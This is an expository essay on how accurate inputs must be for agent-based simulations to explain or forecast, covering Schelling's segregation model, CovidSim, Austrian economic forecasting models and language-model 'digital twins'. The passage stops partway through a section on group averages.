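# Explanatory and Predictive Simulation of AI Agent Populations: How Accurate the Inputs Must Be

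## Explaining and forecasting with simulated agents

An agent-based model simulates a population by simulating its individual members. The modeller specifies the agents, which may stand for households, traders, animals or computer programs, and gives each one rules for responding to what it sees around it. The modeller then runs the simulation and observes what the whole population does. Researchers mainly use these models to try to explain a known pattern, such as segregation in a city, by showing how individual behaviour could produce it, or to try to forecast what a real population will do.

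The usual advice is that a forecast needs much more accurate inputs than an explanation, but it is unclear how much more accurate. The question has become practical now that the simulated agents are often AI systems. Some are language models playing people, such as voters or shoppers. Others represent AI agents that a company plans to release. In the second case, the simulated agent and the real one can be the same program, which should make at least some inputs easier to get right.

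### Schelling's checkerboard

The best-known agent-based model comes from *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), in which the economist Thomas Schelling asked how far two groups could separate through individual choices alone. He worked it out by hand, with counters on a board.

Schelling scattered 138 counters at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, half of them in each of two colours, and left the other 70 squares empty. Each counter represented a person, whose neighbours were the people on the eight surrounding squares. Everyone wanted at least half of their neighbours to share their colour, and anyone discontented moved to the nearest vacant square that met this demand. Each move changed both the old neighbourhood and the new one, so some contented people became discontented and moved too. Schelling continued until nobody wanted to move.

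At the start, 43 of the 138 people were discontented, and the average person had about as many neighbours of the other colour as of their own. By the end, about four-fifths of the average person's neighbours shared their colour, and the number of people with no neighbours of the other colour had risen from 13 to 54. People's preferences didn't require this separation, since alternating the colours like the squares of a checkerboard would have satisfied everyone.

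Schelling then varied the share of like neighbours that people wanted. The board ended with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one when people wanted about a third, and more than four when they wanted half. Most of the change came as the share they wanted rose from about 35 to 50 per cent.

Schelling also varied the order in which people moved. Starting from the same initial scatter, working outwards from the centre of the board left about 40 per cent of people with no neighbour of the other colour, while working down from the top left corner left two-thirds. The maps looked different, but both showed obvious segregation. He concluded that the particular outcome depends very much on the order of moves, "the character of the outcome not very much".

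Schelling's model works well as an illustration, meaning a run that shows an idea or a possibility without accounting for any real case. It shows that sharp segregation does not imply strong prejudice, because mild preferences are enough to produce it. This does not establish that the model explains segregation in any actual city. Schelling left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and he did not claim that either was less powerful than individual choice. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page in an online research notebook, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how racial segregation in America arose. Answering that charge for a given city would require evidence about what residents wanted and whether they were free to move where they liked.

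Schelling's model does not forecast what will happen in any real city. He thought his measurements "unlikely to have any quantitative analogue in the living world", though he allowed that comparisons between runs, such as the effect of shrinking the minority, might also hold there. A forecast for a real city would require knowing its residents' preferences and incomes, where they live now, and which housing is vacant. Even with all of this, the forecaster would not know the order in which people would move.

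### How much accuracy each use needs

Siebers and Aickelin (2008), in *Introduction to Multi-Agent Simulation*, give the usual advice in its plainest form. They list three questions that a simulation might answer:

- What behaviour can one expect under any given combination of parameters and starting conditions?
- What kind of behaviour will a particular real system show in the future?
- What state will that system reach?

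The question about arbitrary parameters calls for what they call an explanatory model, which "requires less data accuracy". Both questions about the future of a real system require a predictive model, which "needs highly accurate input data" for its output to be credible. They caution that such predictions show trends rather than precise values.

The caveat is in tension with the rule, because a forecast that only has to get a trend right may not need very accurate inputs. Siebers and Aickelin don't quantify "highly accurate" or explain how to do so. Their explanatory category is also rather broad. A question about arbitrary parameters need not concern any observed pattern, so the category includes both an abstract exercise like Schelling's and a serious attempt to explain the history of one city.

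Methodologists of social simulation have since distinguished seven purposes a model can serve: prediction, explanation, description of a particular case, theoretical exploration of what a set of rules implies, illustration, analogy, and social learning, in which a group of people build a model together to understand one another's view of a problem. Prediction, explanation and description are judged directly against observed evidence, while the other purposes concern ideas or communication between people. In the methodologists' view, code is predictive or explanatory only relative to a purpose, and anyone who reuses a model for a new purpose has to justify it again.

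Their strict test for prediction requires a model to reliably anticipate some well-defined aspect of data that the modeller does not yet know, accurately enough to be useful. The aspect can be a number, the shape of a trend, or the claim that some event will not happen, as long as people can check it afterwards without argument. The requirement that the data be unknown rules out much common practice. Modellers often fit a model to one part of a data set and test it on the rest, but if the model fails on the held-back part, they tend to adjust it and try again. After a few rounds, they have fitted the model to the held-back part too.

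To explain a pattern, a simulation must instead use plausible mechanisms and show, through a traceable chain of causes, how they produce it. In 1993, the anthropologist Stephen Lansing and his collaborator James Kremer roughly met this standard with a simulation of Balinese farmers, whose temples regulate how they share water. They compared the temple system with alternatives to show what it achieved, which helped explain an arrangement Lansing had studied in the field. Their results did not justify predicting similar temples wherever farmers share water.

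A model built for one purpose can mislead when it is used for another. A modeller building an explanation repeatedly adjusts the model to the data, and in the process fits it to accidents of those data that will not recur, so the model may predict poorly. Readers can also mistake an explanation for a prediction. The Club of Rome's world model of 1972 showed how delayed feedback between population, industry and resources could end in collapse. *The Limits to Growth*, the report that presented the model, stated that its graphs were not exact predictions, but much of the public argument treated them as predictions.

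### Growing a pattern and explaining it

The most influential account of explanation in this field comes from Joshua Epstein, who has defended it since the 1990s and restates it in *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023). He holds that to explain a social pattern, one must show how it could emerge, on a human time scale, in a population of agents whose thinking is psychologically plausible. His motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it." Epstein stresses that growing a pattern is not enough to explain it, because a simulation can grow the right pattern in an absurd way, and several quite different sets of rules may grow the same one.

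In one variant of Schelling's segregation model, each person wanted three neighbours of their own colour among the eight surrounding squares and treated neighbours of the other colour like empty space. Just over 75 per cent of neighbours ended up being the same colour, and 38 per cent of people had no neighbour of the other colour. These figures are close to those Schelling got when everyone demanded that at least half their neighbours be their own colour, so someone looking only at the finished map could not tell the two motives apart. For Epstein, a set of rules that produces a pattern is a candidate explanation for it, and choosing between candidates requires new evidence about individuals.

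Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) turn this idea into a four-level scale in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*. A model ranks higher as its builder commits to more claims that could turn out to be wrong.

| Level | What the modeller has supplied | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation with no stated target | Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many neighbours they have |
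| 1 | A target pattern, defined so that one can check whether it appears | Language models playing strategic games, to see which strategies they adopt |
| 2 | A hypothesis about which parts of the simulation stand for which real causes | Schelling's segregation model |
| 3 | Evidence that bears on that hypothesis | A model of the Long House Valley from AD 800 to 1350, with harvests reconstructed from tree rings and soils |

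The distinctions are more dependable than the scores. When two reviewers independently rated the same 15 papers, their agreement was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After Zhao and colleagues revised the guidelines, agreement was still only 0.26 for claims about whole populations. Partly for this reason, they turned the rating scale into a checklist.

A model's level on the scale does not determine how well it forecasts. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a barometer. People can use a falling reading to predict bad weather without knowing how storms form, but the reading does not cause the weather, so pushing the needle back up will not prevent rain. A Level 1 simulation can be useful in the same way while conditions resemble those in which someone has tested it. The lack of a mechanism begins to matter when the forecast concerns an untried intervention, such as a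 change to the rules of a social network, because the forecaster then has to know which parts of the model are causally responsible for the outcome.

### What goes in and what comes out

An input is anything the modeller must supply before the simulation can run. Separating inputs into five kinds is useful because a modeller may know one kind very well and be guessing at another.

| Input | On Schelling's board | In a population of AI agents |
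|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The share of like neighbours people demand, and the rule for moving | How likely an agent is to take each action, given what it sees |
| Mix of agents | The ratio of the two colours | Which AI models and instructions are present, and in what proportions |
| Interaction network | The eight surrounding squares | Who sees whose messages |
| Environment | The size of the board and its vacant squares | The platform, its ranking rules, any prices or rewards |
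| Starting state | The first random scatter | Opening posts, initial opinions, stored memories |

A simulation can use the correct average for a trait and still misrepresent how that trait varies among agents. Schelling gave all agents of one colour the same demand for like-coloured neighbours. Later researchers gave each agent its own demand and found that when a large share of agents were either very tolerant or very intolerant, the board could settle into a mix of segregated and integrated patches. Their runs with a single shared demand did not produce this pattern.

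The output side needs the same care, because "a forecast" can mean at least four things.

- The direction of an effect: if people become more demanding about their neighbours, does segregation go up or down?
- A tipping point, which is a value of some input at which a small change produces a large change in the collective outcome. In many versions of Schelling's model an integrated board gives way to a segregated one when the demand reaches about a third.
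- The distribution of outcomes: over many runs, how often do more than half the people end up with no neighbour of the other colour?
- A single outcome: which squares will each colour occupy at the end?

How accurate an input must be depends on what the simulation is for. If a person on Schelling's board has all eight neighbouring squares occupied and demands at least 26 per cent like neighbours, three of the eight must match. At 37 per cent the number is still three, so an error of eleven points changes nothing this person does. At 38 per cent it rises to four, so an error of one point between 37 and 38 changes this person's behaviour, and everyone's at once if they all share the same threshold. A forecast of direction would probably still hold despite such an error, but a forecast of the tipping point might not. Even a perfect measurement of everyone's preferences would not determine the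 final map, because it also depends on who happens to move first. This path dependence, in which the final result depends on early and partly random events, limits a forecast of a single outcome however good the other inputs are.

A vague question about accuracy is therefore unhelpful. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) similarly criticizes policymakers who treat a simulation as a crystal ball. They pose a scenario, read the resulting story and ask whether to trust it. The paper argues that the question of trust has no answer in that form, and that people judge outputs one at a time when they could be comparing results across conditions.

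All of this assumes that the modeller can specify the agents' behaviour before the run. When agents keep learning from one another, as some pricing algorithms do, explaining is harder to separate from forecasting, because the agents' behaviour is partly a product of the simulation.

### When a language model makes the decisions

In a traditional agent-based model, the modeller writes the agents' behaviour in code. An LLM agent makes its decisions by querying a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with a prompt that describes its situation. The prompt often includes a persona, a passage that assigns the agent an identity, such as an age, an occupation and a set of political views. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes how older agents executed a fixed policy, whereas the language model interprets a description in ordinary language.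 The modeller no longer writes the behaviour and may not know exactly what it is. As Zhao and colleagues point out, using a persona also assumes that the model's training data contain the relevant facts about how such a person behaves. This assumption needs to be checked for each use.

In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) used a language model for just one step of one agent's routine in a Schelling model with about 320 agents on a 20-by-20 board. Every agent in one group described itself with the sentence "Sky is beautiful", and every agent in the other with "Fire is beautiful". According to the prompt, the LLM agent belonged to the blue team or the red team and liked only that colour. It had to classify its neighbours as similar or different based on their sentences. Ordinary code then determined whether the agent was content and moved it if it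 was not.

Blando and colleagues tried four sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of models that people can run on their own machines, and even this task was too hard for the two smallest. The model with 0.8 billion parameters misjudged the sentence about the sky in every trial, and the one with 2 billion got stuck when it had three neighbours to sort. The models with 4 and 9 billion parameters made no mistakes in 24 trials each.

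In the full simulation, the share of contented agents followed the same course with the LLM agent as without it. This suggests that the LLM agent was integrated correctly, but it is little evidence about how populations of such agents behave. One agent in 320 can directly shift the share by only about 0.3 percentage points, and the team allowed its estimates a margin up to 10 points wide. Twenty runs of the original model took 2 seconds, while twenty runs with one LLM agent took 8,917 seconds, or about two and a half hours. If all 320 agents had consulted the LLM one after another at that pace, the same experiment would have taken about a month.

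Calibration means setting a simulation's inputs so that its output fits data the modeller already has. In a Schelling model, this might mean adjusting the agents' demand for like neighbours until the simulated city is as segregated as the real one is in census data. Validation means checking the model against data not used to build or calibrate it.

Research with LLM agents has so far been weak on both. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) reports that most work using language models to simulate people is not calibrated against observed behaviour, and relies on whether the results look reasonable or agree with controlled experiments. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 22 of 35 studies validated their simulations mainly by having people or other language models judge whether the output was believable. They also found papers that presented evidence about single agents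 as evidence about the population. One paper supported its account of how fake news spreads by showing that its agents shared news in keeping with their personalities and friendships. The simulated spread could be wrong even if the agents passed that test, because it also depends on the network and on how each agent reacts to what the others have already shared.

Because LLM agents are expensive to run, some modellers replace them with surrogates, which are cheaper statistical models. They put the language model in many situations, record how often it takes each action, and fit a formula to the results. The formula estimates the agent's response function, which is the probability that the agent takes an action, given what it sees. The simulation then draws each decision from the formula instead of querying the language model. No such formula is exact, and its errors affect every decision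 in the run.

One common measure of the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It expresses how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and it is zero when they are identical. If the true probabilities of the possible actions are p and the surrogate's are q, one computes p × ln(p/q) for each action and adds up the results. The unit is the nat, after the natural logarithm in the formula. Suppose an agent in fact reposts a message with probability 0.5, and the surrogate puts the figure at 0.6. The divergence is

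0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.02 nats.

That is a small error by most standards. After 100 independent decisions by the real agent, the evidence would typically favour 0.5 over 0.6 by only about eight to one. Believing 0.55 instead of 0.6 cuts the divergence by about three quarters, to 0.005 nats.

How much the 0.02 nats matter again depends on the forecast. If 1,000 such agents each decide independently whether to repost, the surrogate forecasts about 600 reposts, while the real population produces about 500, give or take 16. The surrogate would be right to forecast that more than a quarter of the agents will repost. It would also forecast, with near certainty, that a majority will repost, which happens only about half the time. If the agents can see and react to one another's reposts, early errors affect later decisions, and the same 0.02 nats may distort the forecast far more,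 or hardly at all.

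## Forecasting an epidemic and an economy with hand-written rules

Modellers forecast with simulated populations long before language models could play the agents. Other researchers can rerun these older models with different inputs and see how much the output changes. Two are especially useful here because researchers have compared their output with what later happened. CovidSim simulated the spread of COVID-19 through Britain, and a model of the Austrian economy simulated every resident and firm in the country.

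### How CovidSim works

Epidemiologists at Imperial College London built CovidSim by adapting a program they had written to plan for pandemic influenza. It places simulated individuals on a map according to detailed population data, groups them into households and assigns them to schools, universities and workplaces. An infected person cannot infect anyone during an initial latent period. After that, they may infect the people they live, study or work with, and people they meet in the wider community. Some infected people need intensive care, and some die.

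The model represents policies as changes in contact between people. Closing schools, for example, removes contacts between pupils but adds contacts at home. The modeller sets in advance how much social distancing reduces contact and how long a sick person takes to isolate, so the simulated people do not decide whether to comply.

In March 2020 the Imperial team used CovidSim to compare policies for Britain. With no control measures and no spontaneous change in people's behaviour, the model projected about 510,000 deaths. The team also simulated a package of isolation of the sick, quarantine of their households, general social distancing, and closure of schools and universities. Distancing and closures began whenever weekly intensive-care admissions passed a threshold, and ended when admissions fell far enough. For one version of this package, the model projected 8,700 deaths over about two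 years. The results helped move the UK government from pursuing herd immunity to suppressing the virus.

Both figures were scenario projections, which are estimates of what would happen if certain conditions held, such as a particular policy and rate of spread. To forecast what will happen, a modeller must also predict which conditions will hold.

The figure of 510,000 deaths assumed that Britain would do nothing. Britain did act, partly because of the projection itself, so no death count can confirm or refute that figure. Researchers can check a projection only if the conditions it assumed roughly came about, or if someone reruns the model with the conditions that did. The Imperial team's main message was that doing nothing would be disastrous and that the government would need several measures at once. The team did not claim that its settings would match the deaths of the following months.

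### Which inputs moved the death toll

A group of computational scientists in Amsterdam, London and Poznań later tested how strongly CovidSim's projected deaths depended on its inputs. They counted 940 inputs in the program, many of which, such as the vaccination settings, were not used in the COVID-19 runs. With advice from the Imperial team, the group varied 60 of them and kept the 19 that mattered most. They gave each of the 19 a range of values, all treated as equally likely, and ran CovidSim 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

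Both scenarios used the full package of measures. They differed in when distancing and closures began and ended, and in the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune.

| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive-care cases that start distancing and closures | 60 | 400 |
| Weekly intensive-care cases at which they end | 15 | 300 |
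| Share of the variation in deaths due to the top three inputs | about 50% | about 67% |
| Average spread of the inputs, relative to their means | 20% | 20% |
| Average spread of projected deaths, relative to their mean | 61% | 39% |

The three most influential inputs were the latent period, the delay before a sick person isolates, and the effectiveness of social distancing. The latent period is biological, while the other two depend on human behaviour and government policy (Medical Xpress, *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations*, 2021). The latent period mattered mainly at the start of the epidemic. The inputs describing geography and places of contact had comparatively little effect, even though the map was detailed.

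CovidSim roughly tripled the uncertainty of its inputs in the stricter scenario and doubled it in the looser one. We should expect some amplification, because errors compound early in an epidemic. Over forty days, infections multiply by 1,024 if they double every four days, but by 256 if they double every five. A one-day error in the doubling time therefore produces a fourfold error in the number of infections.

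In the stricter scenario, average deaths across the runs were almost double the 9,500 that the updated program gave with Imperial's own settings. The runs also showed a small chance of a death toll five or six times Imperial's published figure. Timing was just as uncertain. In the looser scenario, a run with Imperial's settings reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but other plausible inputs produced the same number in under 200 days.

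That would be a poor forecast of the death toll, but it may have been good enough for the government's decision. Six times 8,700 is about 52,000, still about a tenth of the 510,000 deaths forecast for doing nothing. The comparison is rough because the group did not vary the inputs of the do-nothing case. But the inputs would have had to be wrong by far more than these ranges allow for the model to predict fewer deaths under that policy.

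In the stricter scenario, the model clearly projected fewer deaths than were recorded. The looser scenario came closer, but its epidemic still took off too slowly, and the group concluded that the real one must have begun earlier than Imperial had assumed. They had fixed the reproduction number and the thresholds within each scenario, and varying 19 other inputs did not make up for this. Three inputs accounted for most of the spread among the simulated outcomes, but they did not explain why those outcomes differed from the recorded deaths. A sensitivity analysis can rank only the inputs that are varied, and some of the most important ones here seem to have been fixed as part of the scenario.

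### An economy with one agent per person

Economists were rather late to start forecasting with agent-based models. In 2009 Doyne Farmer and Duncan Foley wrote that such a model might in principle make useful forecasts of the economy, but they called the idea ambitious and compared the work involved to climate modelling. For years afterwards, most agent-based models of whole economies did not represent any particular country. Their builders checked whether the models could generate familiar patterns such as booms and crashes.

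Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, forecast Austria's economy and compared the forecasts' accuracy with that of standard methods. Their model has an agent for each of Austria's roughly 8.9 million people and for every firm, across 62 industries. In each simulated quarter, firms estimate growth and inflation from past data, set their output and prices, hire workers, buy materials and borrow from a bank. Households spend a fixed share of their expected income, about 94 per cent in late 2010, and search among firms for what they want to buy. The government collects taxes and pays benefits. Adding up the value of the final goods and services gives gross domestic product (GDP).

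The team took most of the inputs directly from official statistics.

| Source | What it supplied |
|---|---|
| Census and business registers | The number of people in and out of the workforce, and of firms in each industry |
| Input–output tables, which record what industries buy from one another | The materials each industry needs, and what households and government buy |
| Government and sector accounts | Tax rates, the share of income spent, dividends |
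| Laws, banking rules and practice | Unemployment benefits, limits on lending |
| Economic time series from 1997 onwards | How exports, imports, government spending and the euro-area economy tend to move |

A few numbers were rough assumptions. For instance, the team set the number of foreign buyers at half the number of Austrian firms. The team also had to choose the behavioural rules, which no statistical office could have supplied. But it did not tune the inputs to improve the GDP forecasts, so the test is stronger evidence than a good fit achieved by tuning would have been.

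### The score against simple formulas

Poledna and colleagues started the model from each of 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019, ran it up to three years ahead and averaged 500 runs each time. They scored the forecasts by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared miss, which makes large misses count heavily.

The simplest competitor was a first-order autoregression, or AR(1). To forecast GDP, it predicts next quarter's growth from this quarter's:

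next quarter's growth = c + φ × this quarter's growth

The forecaster estimates the two constants, c and φ, from past data and applies the formula repeatedly to forecast further ahead. A vector autoregression, or VAR(1), extends this to several variables, here eight, and predicts each from the latest values of all of them. A vector error correction model, or VECM, adds long-run relationships between the variables. The last competitor was a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model, or DSGE model, of the kind central banks use, in which households and firms plan ahead optimally.

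The table shows the percentage by which each model reduced the error in forecasting GDP. A minus sign means the error was larger.

| Quarters ahead | Agent-based model against VAR(1) | VECM against VAR(1) | Agent-based model against AR(1) | DSGE model against AR(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −13.0 | 11.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 37.7 | −1.8 | −5.7 |
| 4 | 25.6 | 56.6 | −5.5 | −8.2 |
| 8 | 46.0 | 67.1 | −3.4 | −2.0 |
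| 12 | 49.2 | 64.6 | −2.7 | 3.7 |

The agent-based model was less accurate than the VAR(1) at one quarter but had about half its error at three years. The VAR(1) was a weak benchmark at three years, with a typical error of about 5.8 per cent of GDP. The agent-based model, with millions of agents, had a typical error of about 3.0 per cent, close to the 2.9 per cent of the AR(1), a formula with two constants. The VECM was more accurate than the agent-based model at every horizon.

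None of the agent-based model's differences in the table is statistically significant. Its only significant gain over the AR(1) was a 1.5 per cent smaller error in forecasting inflation a year ahead. Its forecasts of household consumption were 16 per cent worse at one quarter and 20 per cent better at three years, though either result could be chance. Poledna, Miess and Hommes (2020) wrote in an early version of the work, *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model*, that the model could "significantly outperform" the VAR and DSGE models in the long run. The published article claims only that it can compete with them.

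The test was also easier than real forecasting because the team used the final economic figures, which no forecaster would have had at the time. Statistical offices revise their figures for years, and Austria's input–output tables appear four to five years late. The team acknowledges this and explains that they mainly wanted to see how well the model fitted the Austrian economy.

Unlike the AR(1), the model breaks the economy down by industry and can simulate a policy. Its accuracy varied by industry. For real estate, its error three years ahead was nearly four times that of a VAR, partly because national accounts estimate rents by a convention that the model does not represent.

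The policy simulation went better. In April 2020 the team projected that a lockdown lasting until mid-May would shrink Austria's GDP by slightly more than 6 per cent that year, and the actual fall was 6.6 per cent. This was a scenario projection that used assumptions about foreign trade from the consultancy Oxford Economics and about layoffs by industry from the Austrian employment service. The close match is encouraging, but the scenario did not include the lockdown Austria entered that November, so some of the errors may have cancelled out.

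### Central banks and crises

The Bank of Canada adapted the Austrian model to its own economy. *CANVAS* (Hommes, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this version, which has one agent for every hundred people or firms. The model forecast GDP growth and consumption better than the bank's own DSGE model and was competitive with a VAR. The bank uses it to support its projections and to explore alternative scenarios. When the bank introduced the model, it still relied mainly on two other large models for its projections.

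Economists have also used this kind of model to explain past events. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that they used it to attribute Canada's inflation after the pandemic first to input costs, then to expectations of further inflation, and finally to rising demand from other firms as the economy reopened.

The case for forecasting with agents would be stronger if they could forecast a crisis that simpler methods missed. Hommes and Poledna (2023), in *Analyzing and forecasting economic crises with an agent-based model*, built a version for the euro area and tested it on a period that included the 2008 financial crisis. In this version, firms borrow against their assets, so a fall in asset values can cut lending and investment. Its error in forecasting GDP was 5 per cent lower than the AR(1)'s one quarter ahead and 70 per cent lower three years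 ahead.

The DSGE model did almost as well, with a 69 per cent improvement at three years, and neither result was statistically significant. The test used 48 starting quarters, but the forecasts overlapped and covered only one great recession, so they provide much less evidence than 48 independent forecasts would.

The more distinctive result in *Forecasting economic crises* (Hommes and Poledna, 2026) is that the simulated economy fell into a severe recession around the worst phase of the real recession, without any outside shock. The simulated recession was milder because the model could not generate the collapse in world trade. When Hommes and Poledna fed in the actual path of exports, the model also reproduced the depth of the recession and the slow recovery. They attribute the result to feedback loops that economists usually suppress when they simplify DSGE models to solve them.

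It is still hard to call this a strict forecast. Hommes and Poledna set the inputs using only data up to each starting quarter, but they designed the model after the 2008 crisis and chose its features partly in response to criticism of the models that had failed to predict it. Forecasting a crisis that has not yet happened would be a better test.

### Scenarios or numbers

The physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, in *To make sense of complex systems, send in the agents*, thinks economists should stop trying to get exact numbers from these models. He argues that simulated economies can have tipping points, and that the probability of a rare event can depend exponentially on the parameters. If the yearly chance of a financial crash were e^(−10s), where s measures how cautious banks are, it would be 0.7 per cent at s = 0.5 and 1.8 per cent at s = 0.4. Underestimating s by a fifth would therefore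 multiply the estimated risk by 2.7, and few economists could measure caution to within a fifth.

Since agent-based models are also hard to calibrate, Bouchaud would use them as "all-purpose scenario generators". A modeller would run many versions of an economy to find out what could go wrong and how, including failures nobody had thought of. People could then prepare for a crisis without knowing its date or exact probability.

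The forecasters' best reply is *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024). It extended the Austrian model with a housing market, calibrated the behavioural parameters that official statistics do not supply, and made three-year forecasts for 38 countries. In 33 of them, the new model's overall error across GDP, inflation, consumption, government spending and investment was lower than that of both the AR(1) and the earlier agent-based model. National economies rise and fall together, so the 38 results are not independent, but they are much better evidence than Austria alone.

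Wiese and colleagues also argue that forecasting and scenarios belong together, because a model that can track a real economy gives people more reason to trust what it implies about an untried policy. This seems partly right. A good record under existing policies does not show that people would keep following the same rules under a new one, an objection economists call the Lucas critique. But a modeller who never compares output with events has even less reason to trust the model's scenarios. Scenarios also need accurate inputs, as CovidSim showed when its simulated epidemics took off too slowly.

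Much of the disagreement depends on how close an economy is to a tipping point. In calm years it is probably far from one, and small errors in the inputs have little effect on the forecast. But next quarter also tends to resemble this one then, so an AR(1) is hard to beat. An agent-based model can add the most when the economy is about to change course, but that is also when Bouchaud's objection is strongest and there are the fewest past cases to test the model on.

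### Where the economic forecasts went wrong

As with CovidSim, much of the error in the Austrian forecasts came from outside what the model simulated in detail. Poledna and colleagues repeated their test after giving the models the actual future paths of exports, imports and government spending. Three years ahead, the agent-based model's error in GDP fell from about 3.0 to 1.3 per cent. The error of the corresponding simple formula fell almost as much, from 2.9 to 1.4 per cent. The errors fell partly because all three quantities are used to calculate GDP. Still, these inputs, which the agents did not determine, affected the forecast far more than the choice between a formula and a simulation of millions of people.

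A few inputs inside the model also determined much of its results. Wiese and colleagues singled out seven of the parameters they calibrated as the most influential. Five affect how much firms plan to produce, and two affect their prices. These are behavioural inputs, which modellers usually have to infer because nobody publishes them.

*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) reduced the inputs the most. The model uses about 2,000 workers and one input–output table for each country and year, plus figures for the working population and the normal rate of unemployment. All countries share the same behavioural rules. For Austria from 2011 to 2019, its forecasts of annual growth were off by 1.22 percentage points on average, within the range Jaraiz gives for professional forecasters.

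For Austria, the average error was only 0.42 points in the five years that Jaraiz classes as free of crises, but a forecaster would have to know in advance which years those were. The same program overestimated German growth by 3.7 points on average and French growth by 2.8, a problem that tests on Austria alone would not have revealed. Jaraiz attributes the overestimates to feedback between household wealth and spending, which makes the forecasts too high where growth is persistently low or the economy depends heavily on exports.

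Comparing a simulation with a simple baseline helps a forecaster avoid being impressed by detail alone. If the AR(1) does as well as the simulation, the extra inputs have not improved that forecast, even if they are accurate and make the simulation more realistic. In *MACROCAST* (2026), a comparison across 123 economic series, the standard econometric models typically did no better than an AR(1). But a neural network built for forecasting time series had a lower error than the AR(1) on most of the series, at every horizon from one to twelve periods ahead.

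## Language-model agents standing in for people

The teams that modelled Britain's epidemic and Austria's economy had good data on households and firms, but they had to assume or infer much of people's behaviour. Language models are another source of that input. Their training data include a vast amount of writing by and about people, so a modeller can describe a person and a situation and ask the model what the person would do.

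Language-model agents standing in for people might accurately predict what one particular person would answer, what a group would answer on average, or what happens when many people react to one another. Almost all the evidence concerns the first two.

### Building an agent from a person

The easiest method is to write a persona that lists a few demographic facts and let the model fill in everything else. Li and Tao (2026) point out in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that many different ways of making decisions fit the same short description, and that models tend to fill the gap with stereotypes. Small changes in a persona's wording can also change the agent's behaviour.

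A modeller can instead give an agent much more information about a real person. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents for just over 1,000 Americans from transcripts of two-hour interviews. Another team built the Twin-2K-500 data set by asking more than 2,000 Americans over 500 questions each about their personality, finances, reasoning and background. Each person's answers run to about 128,000 characters, all of which go into the prompt. People call this kind of agent a digital twin.

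A third method is fine-tuning, or training the model further on recorded human behaviour. One group fine-tuned a model on 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 social science experiments. On studies that were not in its training data, the fine-tuned model's predictions matched the spread of human answers 26 per cent better than the original model's did.

### Predicting one person's answers

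Park's interview-based agents scored 85 per cent on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. This does not mean that they gave the right answer 85 per cent of the time. People often answer the same question differently when asked again, so the team divided the agents' accuracy by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers:

relative accuracy = agent's accuracy ÷ person's own consistency

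Twin-2K-500 reports an accuracy of 72 per cent for its twins and a relative accuracy of 88 per cent, which implies that people reproduced their own answers with an accuracy of about 82 per cent.

Dividing an agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency is reasonable, because an agent shouldn't be expected to predict a person's answers better than the person's previous answers do. But the ratio alone doesn't show how much the agent learned from the interview. If most people agree on a question, an agent can score well by giving the popular answer for everyone.

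Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job, and put the same questions to their digital twins. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the difference between the two answers divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

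| What the prediction was based on | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A language model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| A language model given 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| A language model given the person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The hundreds of extra answers raised accuracy by 0.002 over 14 demographic facts alone, a difference that could easily be chance. They improved the correlation more, though at 0.197 it is still weak. The correlation measures whether the twins differ from one another in the same way as the people do. If two people answer 2 and 4, their twins are each one point off whether they answer 3 and 3 or 3 and 5, but only 3 and 5 are in the same order as the people's answers.

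Park's team reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for each question. An agent can do well on Park's measure just by giving popular answers.

Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for their main results and found no real improvement with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The best correlation from any set-up was 0.232. These models are all about a year old or more, so the newest models may do better.

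The twins' answers also varied less than the humans' answers, with a smaller standard deviation for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model told nothing about the person than to the person's own. The twins also tended to answer factual questions perfectly where their human counterparts did not.

Some of the twins' apparent successes may have come from memory. People tend to stick with a preselected option. The twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic experiment, but not in a new one testing the same thing. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic experiment, so passing that test is poor evidence that the model would predict behaviour in a new situation.

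### Predicting group averages

A pollster does not need to be right about each person if the errors cancel out, but in the study by Peng and colleagues the errors mostly did not. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which is about as inaccurate as surveying ten people at random.

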